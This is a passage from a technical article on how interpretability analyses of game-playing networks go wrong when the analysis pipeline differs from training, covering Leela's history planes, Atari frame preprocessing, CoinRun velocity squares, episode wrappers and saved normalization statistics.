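Leela can also use evaluations based on the wrong history during normal play. Its cache of network evaluations ignores history by default, so the search may reuse an evaluation computed when the same position was reached through different moves. The developers presumably wouldn't accept this if it often ruined the engine's play. But the search can recover from a bad evaluation by looking further ahead, while an interpretability run on the bare network has no search.

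### Finetuning the network to ignore history

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ran into the problem while testing whether Leela's network plans ahead, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, without Leela's search. Their main tool was activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another forward pass to measure its causal effect. For each puzzle, the other pass used a slightly altered board, for example with one pawn removed.

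Including past positions in the input makes such alterations awkward. If the analyst removes a pawn from only the current position, the input shows the pawn disappearing from one half-move to the next. A change in the output could then come from the pawn's absence or from this impossible event. Removing the pawn from all eight positions may make some of the earlier moves illegal or senseless. Jenner and colleagues wanted to generate altered boards automatically, and judged that altering whole histories this way would be much harder.

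They tried zeros, copies of the current position, and invented histories that were legal but meaningless. The choice made no significant difference to the output in most cases, but in some it changed the output a lot, "for unclear reasons". They don't report how many. Cooke's bishop move suggests one possible reason, a tactic that depends on a recently defended square, but nobody seems to have checked whether their cases involved such tactics.

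They solved this by finetuning the network (training it further) until it behaved the same with or without history. They then ran every experiment on the finetuned network with no history. In the thread about Cooke's test, Kevin Kirkpatrick had similarly suggested training one network on positions with full history half the time and none the other half.

Finetuning made blank history planes a normal input for the network, so the researchers could compare original and altered inputs that differed only in the altered piece. In the notation of the first section, they made the training pipeline $p$ match the analysis pipeline $q$ by changing the network $f$, whereas the usual repair is to change $q$.

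Jenner and colleagues' findings are therefore about a finetuned network that differs slightly from the one Leela's developers released. They give two reasons to think the difference matters little. The finetuned network was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games between the two. Some attention heads (components that move information between squares) also seemed to do the same job as before, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Equal strength is weaker evidence than it may appear, because two networks can choose equally good moves in different ways, and this one had just learned to do without an input that it sometimes relied on. Still, a short finetuning run seems unlikely to build a planning mechanism from nothing, so the finding that Leela looks ahead probably holds for the original network, though the exact effect sizes are less certain.

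Some of this can be tested without altered boards, because the probes and the experiments that set individual attention weights to zero use only unaltered positions. The puzzles come from real games, so a researcher could feed the original network the true preceding moves and see whether those results hold.

### What later work does

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis to moves five and seven half-moves into a line of play. Cruz uses the same finetuned network for the same reason. This makes the results comparable with the earlier ones, but we can't use them to determine whether finetuning changed the mechanism.

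Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, may come closer. They describe the network's input as the full 112 planes, including seven past positions. They studied puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. On 8,648 such puzzles, they found signs of look-ahead similar to those Jenner and colleagues found, but with somewhat smaller effects. If these results come from the original weights, they are modest evidence that the mechanism predates the finetuning. The smaller effects are weak evidence of what finetuning did, because the puzzles also differ.

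Researchers who want to do this kind of work without writing their own encoder can use lczerolens, a Python library for interpreting Leela's networks. It offers four input encodings:

| Encoding | Board created from a FEN | Board with at least seven half-moves of history |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (default) | seven blank positions | seven real positions |
| Repeated | seven copies of the current position | seven real positions |
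| No history, repeated | seven copies of the current position | seven copies of the current position |
| No history, zeros | seven blank positions | seven blank positions |

By default, the library leaves the history blank for a middlegame FEN, while the engine fills it in. The same network therefore receives two different inputs for the same position, both with shape (112, 8, 8). Like the library, ChessLC0's *encoding_simple.py*, another encoder in Leela's format, uses zeros for missing history. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) does too, for a different, 52-plane input that lists the last eight half-moves instead of full positions. That project publishes its padding rule along with the order of the planes, so an analyst doesn't have to guess.

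According to a comment in the lczerolens code, the repetition plane may be wrong if the board lacks its full history. The count of half-moves towards a draw under the fifty-move rule may also be mismatched, because *UniMaia* describes it as divided by 99 and lczerolens writes it undivided. An analyst has to find out which scale the loaded weights were trained with.

The blank default matters most for anyone trying to reproduce the look-ahead results. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), an unfinished tutorial by the library's author, directs readers to the official Leela weights and doesn't mention the finetuning. A reader who loads those weights, creates each puzzle from its FEN and keeps the default encoding will give the original network a blank history, one of the options Jenner and colleagues tried and abandoned.

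A quick look at the input would not reveal the problem either. The example in lczerolens' *Encode Boards* creates a position from move 22 of a game, encodes it with the default settings and plots the plane for the current player's rooks. The rooks are in the right places because that plane belongs to the current position, while the seven blank history positions start ten planes later.

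## Image conversion, environment options and episode wrappers

Even with the right frames in the right order, a network receives the wrong input if the analysis code converts screens to numbers differently than the training code did, or if the environment draws the screens differently. Wrappers that start and end episodes determine which situations the policy faces, though they don't change the images.

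### From a colour screen to a small grey one

Stable Baselines3 pools two frames before converting them to grey, and Gymnasium pools them afterwards. The order matters only at pixels where each frame is brighter than the other in at least one of the red, green and blue channels.

In Pong, this happens at the ends of the agent's own paddle. The paddle is green, with red, green and blue values of 92, 186 and 92, and the background is brown (144, 72, 17). The usual formula for brightness is

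$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

which gives 147 for the paddle and 87 for the background. Suppose the paddle moves and a pixel goes from brown to green. Gymnasium takes the larger of 87 and 147, assuming the emulator uses the same formula. Stable Baselines3 takes the larger value in each channel first, which gives 144, 186 and 92, a colour that appears in neither frame and has a brightness of 163. A moving paddle therefore has a lighter strip at each end in one pipeline and a uniform shade in the other. A policy could use the strips to detect from a single frame that its paddle is moving, though it is an open question whether any policy does. The ball and the opponent's paddle are brighter than the background in all three channels, so the order makes no difference to them.

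Mixing up the colour channels has a larger effect. OpenCV, the image library that both pipelines use, puts blue first when it reads an image file. If an analyst saves raw screens as files, reads them back with OpenCV and converts them to greyscale as if red came first, red and blue swap weights. The grey value of the opponent's orange paddle (213, 130, 74) then drops from 148 to 123 and that of the background from 87 to 64, while the ball and the agent's paddle stay the same. The two paddles, which are almost the same grey in the correct images, then differ in shade, so a policy no longer has to tell them apart by position alone.

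Both libraries shrink the image by area averaging, in which each new pixel is the average of the old pixels it covers. The height goes from 210 rows to 84, so each new row covers two and a half old ones. OpenCV's default method, bilinear interpolation, blends only the two nearest rows and ignores every fifth row of the screen. A line one pixel tall can therefore vanish, whereas area averaging would spread it over two rows at 20% strength each. Most objects in these games are taller than that and remain visible under both methods, with slightly different edges, so a difference in resizing method is probably one of the milder mismatches.

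Cropping an image before resizing it changes its geometry. Suppose the training pipeline squeezed the whole Pong screen into 84 by 84 pixels, but the analyst follows a recipe that first cuts 34 rows from the top and 16 from the bottom. Everything in the analyst's images is then 1.31 times as tall as it should be, and the ball's vertical speed increases by the same factor while its horizontal speed stays the same. A ball that moves at 45 degrees on the raw screen moves at 37 degrees in the training images and at 45 degrees in the cropped ones. The crop also removes the score. The cropped images still look like Pong, and someone who has never seen the training images could easily prefer them.

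### Where Stable Baselines3 divides by 255

The last step of image conversion scales whole numbers from 0 to 255 down to the range from 0 to 1. For a pixel with the value 200, there are three possible outcomes:

| Scaling | Value in the first layer | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.784 | the policy scales an 8-bit image, as in training |
| Twice | 0.0031 | the analyst scales the image and the policy scales it again |
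| Not at all | 200 | the analyst passes the image directly to an inner module |

According to Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies*, the division takes place in a function called `extract_features`, which preprocesses the observation and then passes it to a module called `features_extractor`. For images, this module contains the convolutional layers. The library's functions for choosing an action, computing the action probabilities and estimating the value all use `extract_features`, so they all scale the observation. An analyst who attaches recording code to an inner layer and then calls one of these functions gets correctly scaled activations, but calling `features_extractor` directly skips the scaling.

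Two parts of the library's documentation make this mistake easier. The description of `obs_to_tensor`, which prepares an array for the network, lists normalizing images as an example of what the function does, but the code only reorders the axes where necessary, adds a batch dimension and converts the array to PyTorch's format. An analyst who trusts the description could pass the output straight to the inner module. In Stable Baselines3's *Policy Networks*, a guide to building custom networks, one line of an example converts a random image to floating point and feeds it to the convolutional layers without dividing by 255. This is harmless there because the line is only used to count the outputs, but an analyst who copies it to record activations will get the wrong ones.

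Images can be scaled twice even if the analyst never calls an inner module. Gymnasium's wrapper has an option that returns values from 0 to 1. If the analyst turns it on and passes the images to the prediction function of a policy trained on 8-bit images, the policy divides by 255 again, because scaling depends on the observation space saved in the checkpoint, not on the values in the array. This mistake raises no error only when the analyst passes arrays by hand. If the analyst attaches the rescaled environment to the loaded model, the comparison of observation spaces raises an error because the bounds and number type no longer match.

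Stable Baselines3 users are supposed to set `normalize_images` to False for policies that train on images that are already scaled. The checkpoint stores this setting, one of the few parts of the pipeline that it preserves. But the setting doesn't always determine whether the library scales images. According to a user's report, Stable Baselines3's *[Bug]: `is_image_space` works poorly with Gymnasium's `FrameStackObservation`* (2025), the library treats an array as an image only if it has exactly three dimensions. A stack of colour frames from Gymnasium has four, so the library flattens it into a list of numbers instead of using convolutional layers. The division by 255 depends on the same check, so a network trained this way learned from values up to 255, and scaling its input during analysis would introduce a mismatch.

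How much does wrong scaling change the activations? A typical layer in these networks computes

$$h = \max(0,\; c\,Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the correctly scaled input, $W$ the weights and $b$ the biases, which are constants added regardless of the input. With correct scaling, $c = 1$. Without scaling, $c = 255$, so the biases hardly matter and the activations are far too large. With double scaling, $c = 1/255$. Unless the biases are tiny, every screen then produces almost the same activations as a black one.

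If all the biases were zero, wrong scaling would multiply the activations in every layer by $c$ without changing the order of the action scores, so the policy would choose the same top action. Stable Baselines3 starts all biases at zero by default, and training then changes them. A trained network with small biases may still play reasonably well on badly scaled images, so decent play is weak evidence that the scaling is right.

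The action probabilities are more sensitive. Two actions whose scores differ by 0.1 are almost equally likely. Multiplying the scores by 255 increases the difference to 25.5, which makes the odds in favor of the higher-scoring action about 100 billion to one. An analyst who forgot the scaling could therefore report that a policy with nearly even action probabilities was almost deterministic.

### EnvPool and its familiar names

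Researchers who need more speed often replace these wrappers with EnvPool, a library that runs many games in parallel in compiled code. EnvPool's *Atari* describes it as using the same order of wrappers as OpenAI Baselines, an older library from which Stable Baselines3 descends. The output also has a familiar shape, four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Some of the defaults differ, however:

| Setting | Stable Baselines3 | Gymnasium | EnvPool |
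|---|---|---|---|
| Grey conversion | after pooling | before pooling | unspecified |
| Resizing | area averaging | area averaging | area averaging, can be turned off |
| Lost life ends the episode | yes | no | no |
| Fire on reset | yes, if the game has a fire button | no | yes |
| Idle actions at the start | 1 to 30 | 1 to 30 | up to 30 |

The easiest mistake is to match environments by name. EnvPool's `Pong-v5` follows the settings of the NoFrameskip-v4 environments by default, not those of `ALE/Pong-v5`. For example, it has no sticky actions. Someone who reads "Pong-v5" in a methods section and creates `ALE/Pong-v5` gets a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action, where the training run had zero.

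EnvPool converts screens to grey and resizes them in compiled code, so an analyst working in Python can't step through either operation. Its test suite compares raw colour screens with an exact reference, which is good evidence that the emulator draws the same picture, but these tests don't cover the later conversion. The documentation is also ambiguous about pooling, because it describes frame skipping as keeping only the last frame. Taken literally, this means no pooling, whereas the Baselines wrappers do pool. Until someone has run the same stretch of play through both libraries and compared the processed frames, it is safer to analyse an EnvPool-trained policy in EnvPool.

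### Painted velocity in CoinRun

The next settings belong to the environment and change what it renders. The clearest example comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right of a randomly generated level.

The original CoinRun can paint the agent's velocity onto the image as two small squares in the top left corner. The left square shows horizontal speed, from black (full speed left) to white (full speed right). The right square shows vertical speed, from black (falling at full speed) to white (rising at full speed). A newer version of CoinRun is part of Procgen, a set of 16 randomly generated games. According to PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark*, this version has a `paint_vel_info` option, which is off by default, and leaving out the velocity makes the game "significantly more difficult".

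An interpretability study of CoinRun used a network trained on the original game with the velocity squares. The network received one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time and had no memory, so the squares were its only direct source of information about speed. The researchers split the activations of one hidden layer into directions and looked for the screen patches that most activated each one. One direction responded to the velocity squares or the left edge of the screen. Another responded strongly to coins, and also to the white square that appears when the agent runs right at full speed.

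If an analyst runs this network on images from Procgen's CoinRun with the default options, the array still has shape (64, 64, 3), but the corner contains scenery instead of the velocity squares. The weights that processed the squares now process the background, so the network receives a false velocity signal rather than none. A bright patch of sky resembles the signal for running right and jumping, and a dark wall resembles the signal for running left and falling. If the analyst also turns off the backgrounds to get cleaner pictures, the corner will usually be black, which in training meant running left and falling at full speed.

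An analysis using these images would miss the velocity direction or mistake it for an edge detector. The coin direction would look more specific to coins than it is, because the white square that also activates it would never appear. Someone who tested whether the agent's choices depend on its speed would probably find that they don't, even though the training images displayed that speed.

The `paint_vel_info` option caused a similar problem in a Procgen competition. A participant noticed squares in the top left corner of the test videos from all of the top six teams, which had turned the option on. The organizers replied that they would reset such options to their defaults during evaluation, so any agent already trained with the squares would have to play without them. The top six may have had other advantages, so their ranking doesn't show how much the squares helped.

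Other Procgen options replace the artwork with plain rectangles, restrict each game to one visual theme, or show the whole level instead of centring the view on the agent. The PyPI page lists a single observation shape for all of them, so a shape check can't detect a mismatch in these options. EnvPool's version of Procgen also leaves out the velocity by default. But it puts the colour channels first, giving a shape of (3, 64, 64), and this difference will usually stop the program.

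### How episodes start and end

Many Atari games give the player several lives. In Stable Baselines3, losing a life ends the episode by default, which helps the agent learn that dying is bad. When the training code starts a new episode, the wrapper takes one idle action and the same game continues with the next life, so the policy still sees every stage of the game. The wrapper restarts the game only when all the lives are gone.

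Gymnasium has an option with the same purpose, off by default, but its wrapper restarts the whole game after a lost life. A policy trained with this option only ever plays its first life. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of blocks, every training episode then starts with a complete wall, and the counter for remaining lives never goes down. If an analyst later runs the policy through full games, everything after the first lost life is outside its training data. Two papers could therefore both state that episodes end on a lost life but have used very different training data.

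Ending the episode when a life is lost also clears the frame stack. Breakout has five lives, so with Stable Baselines3's defaults, a full game has five episodes and 15 observations with padding. If the analyst turns this setting off, only three observations have padding, and after each later life begins, the stack still contains frames from the previous life. The agent never saw such mixed stacks in training.

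The fire wrapper is for games that don't start until the player presses fire. In Breakout, no ball appears until then. After a reset, the Stable Baselines3 wrapper presses fire and then takes the third action in the game's list, each for a full agent step. In Breakout, the third action moves the paddle right, so the policy takes over after the ball has launched and the paddle has moved.

A policy trained this way never has to act on a screen without a launched ball. Gymnasium's wrapper doesn't press fire, so an analyst who uses it shows the policy that unfamiliar screen. A policy that samples its actions will probably press fire eventually. One that always takes the top-scoring action may never press it, because a screen that barely changes tends to produce the same choice each time. The recording then contains thousands of nearly identical images of a game that hasn't started.

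The fire wrapper and the lost-life setting also interact. Stable Baselines3's wrapper presses fire after every reset, and by default a reset follows every lost life. If the analyst turns off the lost-life setting to record whole games, the wrapper presses fire only once, at the start. The policy plays its first life normally and may then get stuck before the second ball is launched. EnvPool's defaults also press fire on reset but don't reset after a lost life. This failure is easy to misread as a policy that plays well at first and then stops playing.

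Random idle actions at the start of each episode expose the policy to slightly different openings. Stable Baselines3 and Gymnasium both draw the number of idle actions from 1 to 30, so training never starts from the state with no idle actions, which is the only starting state when the wrapper is off. These starting states differ by at most half a second of play, but turning the wrapper off has a more serious effect on the amount of data. If the game is deterministic and the policy always takes the top-scoring action, every episode without idle actions is identical, so 1,000 recorded games contain only one game's worth of states. With idle actions, there are still at most 30 different games.

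For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, a wrapper may add the remaining time to the observation as a number that falls from 1 to 0. Without it, the policy has no signal that the end is near. Leaving the number out during analysis changes the length of the observation and raises an error, but using a different time limit does not. If episodes lasted 1,000 steps in training but the analyst sets the limit to 5,000, the policy receives 0.9 instead of 0.5 after 500 steps. Late states are then labelled as early ones, and the policy also reaches states after step 1,000 that never occurred in training. Filling the slot with a constant has a similar effect, since every state then appears to occur at the same moment.

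### Policies in slightly altered games

A direct test of these mismatches would run a trained policy with the wrong grey conversion, for example, and compare the results. The nearest substitute is work on slightly altered games. HackAtari creates more than 224 variations on 33 or more Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory. Most of the variations simplify the game, so a person should do at least as well as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) relies on this to show that agents learn shortcuts, since an agent that does worse at an easier game has probably learned something other than the intended skill.

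An earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024), compared the scores of PPO agents on original and altered games and reported that performance drops in slightly novel situations. The altered games are still playable. New agents learned to play altered versions of Boxing, Freeway and Pong when trained on them, including a version of Pong with a "lazy" opponent.

Variations that change only colours are the most relevant to image conversion, because a new colour usually becomes a different shade of grey, much as happens when an analyst swaps red and blue. The rules stay the same, so any drop in a policy's score must come from how it responds to the new image.

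Still, a changed game is only indirect evidence about a changed pipeline. In the notation of the first section, HackAtari replaces the state $s$ under the same training pipeline $p$, whereas a mismatch replaces $p$ with $q$ for the same state. The lazy opponent, for example, changes how the other paddle behaves but not how the pipeline processes the screen, so the policy may fail because its strategy no longer works, even if its network still represents every object correctly. A pipeline error cannot cause failure in this way because it leaves the game itself unchanged.

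The changes also affect different parts of the image. HackAtari typically alters only one kind of object, which can break the contrast between objects that a policy relies on. Wrong scaling multiplies every pixel by the same number and preserves those contrasts, while a crop moves everything at once. A policy that fails when its opponent changes colour could tolerate wrong scaling or a crop, or fail on both.

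The effects of mistakes accumulate in a game score. A Breakout agent that misses the ball slightly more often loses its lives sooner, so a small change in its choices can lower its score by more than half. The same change might alter only a few of the policy's actions on a fixed set of recorded frames. A small visual difference that ruins a policy's score may therefore change the activations behind most of its decisions much less.

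## Running normalization statistics

Dividing by 255 suits images because every pixel has the same range. The observations of a simulated robot are usually lists of numbers in different units, such as the height of its torso in metres and the speed of a joint, so no single constant suits them all. Training code often estimates the mean and variance of each number while the agent learns, and uses these normalization statistics to rescale the observations. If the analysis code loses these statistics or uses the wrong ones, the agent receives observations scaled differently than in training, and no error is raised.

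### The formula and the running update

Take one feature, meaning one number in the observation, with the raw value $x$. The VecNormalize wrapper in Stable Baselines3 gives the network

$$z = \text{clip}\left(\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v+e}},\,-c,\,c\right),$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the feature's running mean and variance. The constant $e$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, and the clip keeps the result between $-c$ and $c$, by default −10 and 10. Gymnasium's NormalizeObservation wrapper uses the same formula without the clip.

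The statistics start at $m = 0$ and $v = 1$. Suppose they cover $n$ observations so far, and $k$ new ones arrive with mean $m_b$ and variance $v_b$. The update, as Gymnasium implements it, is

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + (m_b - m)\frac{k}{n+k},$$

$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{n v + k v_b + (m_b-m)^2\,\frac{nk}{n+k}}{n+k}.$$

The last term in the numerator accounts for the distance between the old mean and the new one. The count $n$ starts at 0.0001 instead of 0, so the starting values have almost no influence once real data arrive.

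Every observation has equal weight, so the statistics change more and more slowly. If the mean is 1.2 after a million observations, eight new ones averaging 1.3 raise it only to 1.2000008.

Other training code may use a different average. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *NASDAQ* that equal weighting ignores how the observations change as the agent improves. Their method, SARON, gives recent episodes more weight and leaves out episodes with unusually low returns (total rewards). On 28 simulated control tasks, a basic version of their agent averaged 593 points without normalization, 713 with the Stable Baselines3 method and 744 with SARON. They trained a separate agent for each setting, so the scores show the benefit of normalizing observations but don't measure how a finished policy performs when the statistics are wrong.

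### Part of the policy, stored with the environment

The statistics do the same job as weights in the network's first layer. Leave out the clip and $e$, and write $s = \sqrt{v}$ for the standard deviation. A unit in the first layer with weight $w$ and bias $b$ then computes

$$wz + b = \frac{w}{s}\,x + \left(b - \frac{wm}{s}\right).$$

Normalization subtracts a running mean $m$ from each input and divides the result by a running standard deviation $s$. If the first layer then applies a weight $w$ and a bias $b$, a network that takes raw values could do exactly the same computation with the weight $w/s$ and a different bias. An analyst who omits the normalization has therefore in effect changed every weight and bias in the first layer. Like $w$ and $b$, $m$ and $s$ come from the training data, although by averaging instead of gradient descent.

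Many libraries keep the normalization statistics in an environment wrapper. This is convenient during training because the wrapper already receives every observation, but saving the network doesn't save the statistics. In madlsj's thread *Why is there no design evaluation and save model module?*, on the issue tracker of the reinforcement learning library CleanRL, JamesKCS explained that the wrapper is "really part of the policy/agent", even though the code doesn't represent it that way. The documentation of lagom, another library, includes a warning that performance will be incorrect unless users save and load the observation scalings.

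### What wrong statistics do to the input

Suppose the training run used $m$ and $s$ and the analysis uses $m'$ and $s'$. Ignoring the clip and $e$ again, the network should receive $z = (x-m)/s$ but receives $z' = (x-m')/s'$. Substituting $x = sz + m$ gives

$$z' = \frac{s}{s'}\,z + \frac{m-m'}{s'}.$$

Mismatched normalization statistics scale each feature by one constant and shift it by another. A probe fitted on the wrongly normalized inputs can sometimes compensate for this change, but the network itself can't because its weights are fixed.

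Leaving out normalization is the case $m' = 0$ and $s' = 1$, so the network receives the raw value. Here is what happens to two features that are both one standard deviation above their means:

| Feature | $m$ | $s$ | Raw value $x$ | Correct input | Input without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Feature A has lost most of its variation, even though the 1.3 looks harmless. In training, both features mostly ranged from −2 to 2. Without normalization, the same states give values from 1.0 to 1.4 for A and from −20 to 20 for B. In a unit that weights the two features equally, they contributed equal variance in training, but B now contributes 10,000 times as much as A.

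Many networks use units that are active only when their input exceeds a threshold. If a unit takes a single feature as input and is active when $z > \theta$, the raw value must exceed $m + \theta s$ under the correct pipeline and $m' + \theta s'$ under the wrong one. The next table shows how often such units would be active, assuming the features are normally distributed.

| Feature | Threshold $\theta$ | Active with correct input | Active without normalization |
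|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 31% | almost 100% |
| A | 1.5 | 7% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.5 | 31% | 48% |
| B | 1.5 | 7% | 44% |

For feature A, one unit is nearly always on and the other nearly always off. Neither distinguishes between states any more, so an analyst might conclude that the network ignores the feature. For feature B, both units have become crude detectors of whether the value is positive. Attribution scores also depend on whether they are calculated per unit of the raw value or of the normalized value, even when the statistics are right.

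The clip matters when a feature hardly varied in training. Suppose a sensor read exactly 0 for a million observations. Its running variance is then close to 0, and $\sqrt{v+e}$ is about 0.0001. If the analyst creates a situation where the sensor reads 0.5, Stable Baselines3 passes 10 to the network, while the Gymnasium wrapper passes about 5,000. Copying the statistics from one library to the other is therefore not enough to reproduce the pipeline.

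The order of the wrappers also matters. RL Baselines3 Zoo, a collection of training scripts for Stable Baselines3, normalizes observations before stacking frames (*Source code for rl_zoo3.exp_manager*). The zeros that fill an empty stack therefore represent every feature at its average. If an analyst stacks first and then normalizes each slot, the zero for feature A becomes −12, which is then clipped to −10.

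### Fresh statistics and statistics that keep changing

A newly created wrapper has no statistics from the training run. If its updates are off, it uses $m = 0$ and $v = 1$, which effectively leaves observations unchanged apart from any clipping. The results are stranger if updates are on, as they are by default in both Stable Baselines3 and Gymnasium.

Both wrappers update the statistics with an observation before normalizing it. With a single environment, the first observation is therefore almost equal to the mean, and the update rule gives

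$$z \approx \frac{0.01\,x}{\sqrt{1+x^2}}.$$

This lies between −0.01 and 0.01 for any value of $x$, so the network receives inputs near zero whatever the state. At the second observation, any feature that has changed noticeably is normalized to about 1 if it rose and about −1 if it fell, regardless of the size of the change.

Results now depend on the order in which the analysis processes observations. The table shows what a fresh, updating wrapper returns when given three raw values in ascending order and in descending order.

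| Raw value | Result in the order 0, 1, 2 | Result in the order 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −1.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.01 |

Running the wrapper for longer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A policy that receives these inputs may make its robot fall over, and the statistics then converge to those of a falling robot.

Statistics estimated from recordings of the trained policy are also wrong, because the original statistics cover the agent's early attempts too. Suppose a robot's velocity averaged 0 in the first half of training and 2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each half. Over the whole run, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1, so the trained robot's usual velocity is normalized to about 1. Statistics estimated only from the trained robot would normalize it to 0 and make small variations in velocity about ten times as large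 as they should be.

Statistics loaded from the training run also cause order effects if updates stay on, though usually much smaller ones. After a million training observations, 10,000 analysis steps move the running mean about 1% of the way from the training mean to the analysis mean, and a million steps move it halfway. If an analyst records all the normal episodes before the episodes with an intervention, part of the difference between the two sets may come from this drift.

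Small changes of this kind also happen during training, so a slight drift is probably harmless. According to a comment reposted in Lightrun's *[Bug] VecNormalize fails on SAC/TD3*, Stable Baselines3 keeps past observations in raw form for algorithms that reuse them, and normalizes them again as the statistics change.

When normalization statistics are missing, or frozen but taken from the wrong source, a given raw observation produces the same wrong input every time, regardless of the order in which observations are processed. Repeating the analysis therefore gives consistent results and doesn't reveal the error.

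### One statistics file for many checkpoints

Researchers who study how a policy develops need the normalization statistics from when each checkpoint was saved. According to Stable Baselines3's *Callbacks*, the function that saves checkpoints at regular intervals includes these statistics only if the user asks for them.

The library can also test the agent during training and save the best version so far. Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.callbacks* shows that it copies the current statistics into the test environment before testing, so the reported score is valid, but saves the best model without those statistics.

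RL Baselines3 Zoo adds a step that saves the statistics with each new best model, but it always writes them to the same file and overwrites that file again when training ends. After a completed run, the best model is therefore stored with the final statistics, and the regular checkpoints have none of their own. RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Enjoy a Trained Agent* gives commands for loading the best model or any earlier checkpoint, and an older version of the documentation describes a single folder of saved averages for the test environment. An analyst can easily run a checkpoint from step 10,000 with statistics from step 1,000,000.

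The mismatch matters more when the normalization statistics were saved long after the model checkpoint. If the best model comes from 90% of the way through training, the remaining observations move the running mean by only a tenth of the gap between the average observation before the checkpoint and the average after it. If the checkpoint comes from 1% of the way through, they move it by 99% of that gap.

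Suppose a walking robot's speed had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 at the early checkpoint, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the end of training. A speed of 0.3 normalizes to 1 with the early statistics but to −1.7 with the final ones. Speeds that the early network received as values from −2 to 2 during training now fall between −2.3 and −1.5. A study of learning over time could then find that the network becomes sensitive to speed late in training, when only the match between the network and the statistics has improved.

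The statistics file includes the count $n$, which is roughly the number of observations the wrapper had processed when the file was saved. If the count is near a million and the checkpoint is from step 10,000, the statistics and the checkpoint come from different points in training.

### Separate statistics in parallel environments

Training usually runs several copies of the environment at once. VecNormalize keeps one set of statistics for all of them. CleanRL's PPO script for continuous control wrapped each copy separately, so each had its own statistics, and the same raw state could produce slightly different inputs in different copies.

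In their thread *Poor Evaluation Performance in PPO* (2023), also on CleanRL's issue tracker, sdpkjc asked whether saving only the first copy's statistics would be enough. For a long run, it probably is. If four copies share a million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, each contributes 250 episodes. Even if each episode counted as only one independent observation, the standard error of each copy's mean would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. The first copy's statistics were also used to normalize some of the training inputs, so inputs normalized with them aren't entirely new to the network. The copies' statistics differ more in short runs and at early checkpoints.

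JamesKCS also loaded the statistics from one copy and called the solution hacky. CleanRL's maintainer, vwxyzjn, recommended normalizing all the copies together, which had performed better in the maintainer's experience.

### What users have reported

The best-known symptom is a published policy that fails when someone else runs it. In *Trouble reproducing results*, Stephanehk describes downloading a Stable Baselines3 policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and consistently getting a return of about 1 instead of the stated mean of 3571. The posted code created a new Gymnasium-style normalization wrapper, and the maintainers replied that it didn't load the statistics. Stephanehk closed the discussion without posting a new score.

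The code seems to contain a second mismatch. It adds the remaining time to the observation after normalization, whereas RL Baselines3 Zoo adds such features first and normalizes them with the rest. The return of 1 is also hard to interpret. Walker2d gives about one point for every step the robot stays upright, so the "episodes of 1000 steps" that Stephanehk mentions would normally score far more. The return may be an average per step. The maintainers' diagnosis is very plausible, but we can't tell from this report how much of the drop came from the statistics.

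In the CleanRL thread that madlsj started, JamesKCS saved the observation statistics with a retrained agent and reloaded them. The agent's returns were then similar to those at the end of training. This is better evidence because JamesKCS tried the fix and reported the result, though without exact numbers.

Another user in madlsj's thread had similar symptoms with a different cause. The agent still did badly in evaluation after this user removed the normalization wrappers from training as well. The maintainer got the evaluation to work and blamed subtle errors in how the user called the environment. The posted evaluation code saves each new observation as `s_evl`, but the policy reads `s_eval`, so the policy apparently received the first observation at every step. A low return may indicate a mismatch without identifying which one.

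The CleanRL agent that sdpkjc tested on the one-legged robot Hopper had training curves that looked normal, but it averaged 3.83 in evaluation, with a standard deviation of 5.28. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave similarly poor results. The maintainer attributed the poor scores to the normalization wrappers, whose state had not been saved.

Wrong statistics sometimes degrade a policy only partly. Lightrun's *[Question] Big gap in training vs. test performance* reproduces a report from a Stable Baselines3 user whose four-legged robot scored between 700 and 844 in the last evaluations of training but 355 afterwards. The test code had normalized the observations twice, first with a fresh wrapper and then with the saved statistics. Even if the fresh wrapper's statistics had been correct, the second normalization would have turned the correct inputs of 1 and 1 in the earlier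 example into −2 and 0.1. The user fixed the code and reported that it worked. Someone without the training scores could have mistaken 355 for the policy's normal performance and gone on to interpret the policy.

These are forum reports about individual policies, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures than small ones. They also measure returns in live play, not how much the activations change on a fixed set of states.

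### How current libraries save and freeze statistics

| Library | Where the statistics are | Updates during analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Baselines3 | a separate file that the user has to save | on until the user turns them off |
| RL Baselines3 Zoo | one separate file per run | off in evaluation environments |
| Gymnasium | in the wrapper, which has no save function | on until the user turns them off |
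| TorchRL | in the saved state of the normalization module | only when the code calls the update function |

Stable Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to this arrangement through version 2.9.0 (June 2026). The code in Stable Baselines3's *Examples* saves the model and the statistics separately, loads both, and then turns updates off. The last step is easy to forget. The statistics file also stores the wrapper's settings, and the update setting is normally on because the file comes from a training run.

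The library's comparison of observation spaces doesn't detect missing normalization either. For observations other than images, VecNormalize leaves the declared bounds unchanged, even though the values it returns may lie outside them. According to a comment in the Stable Baselines3 code, updating the bounds would be correct but would break policies people have already saved.

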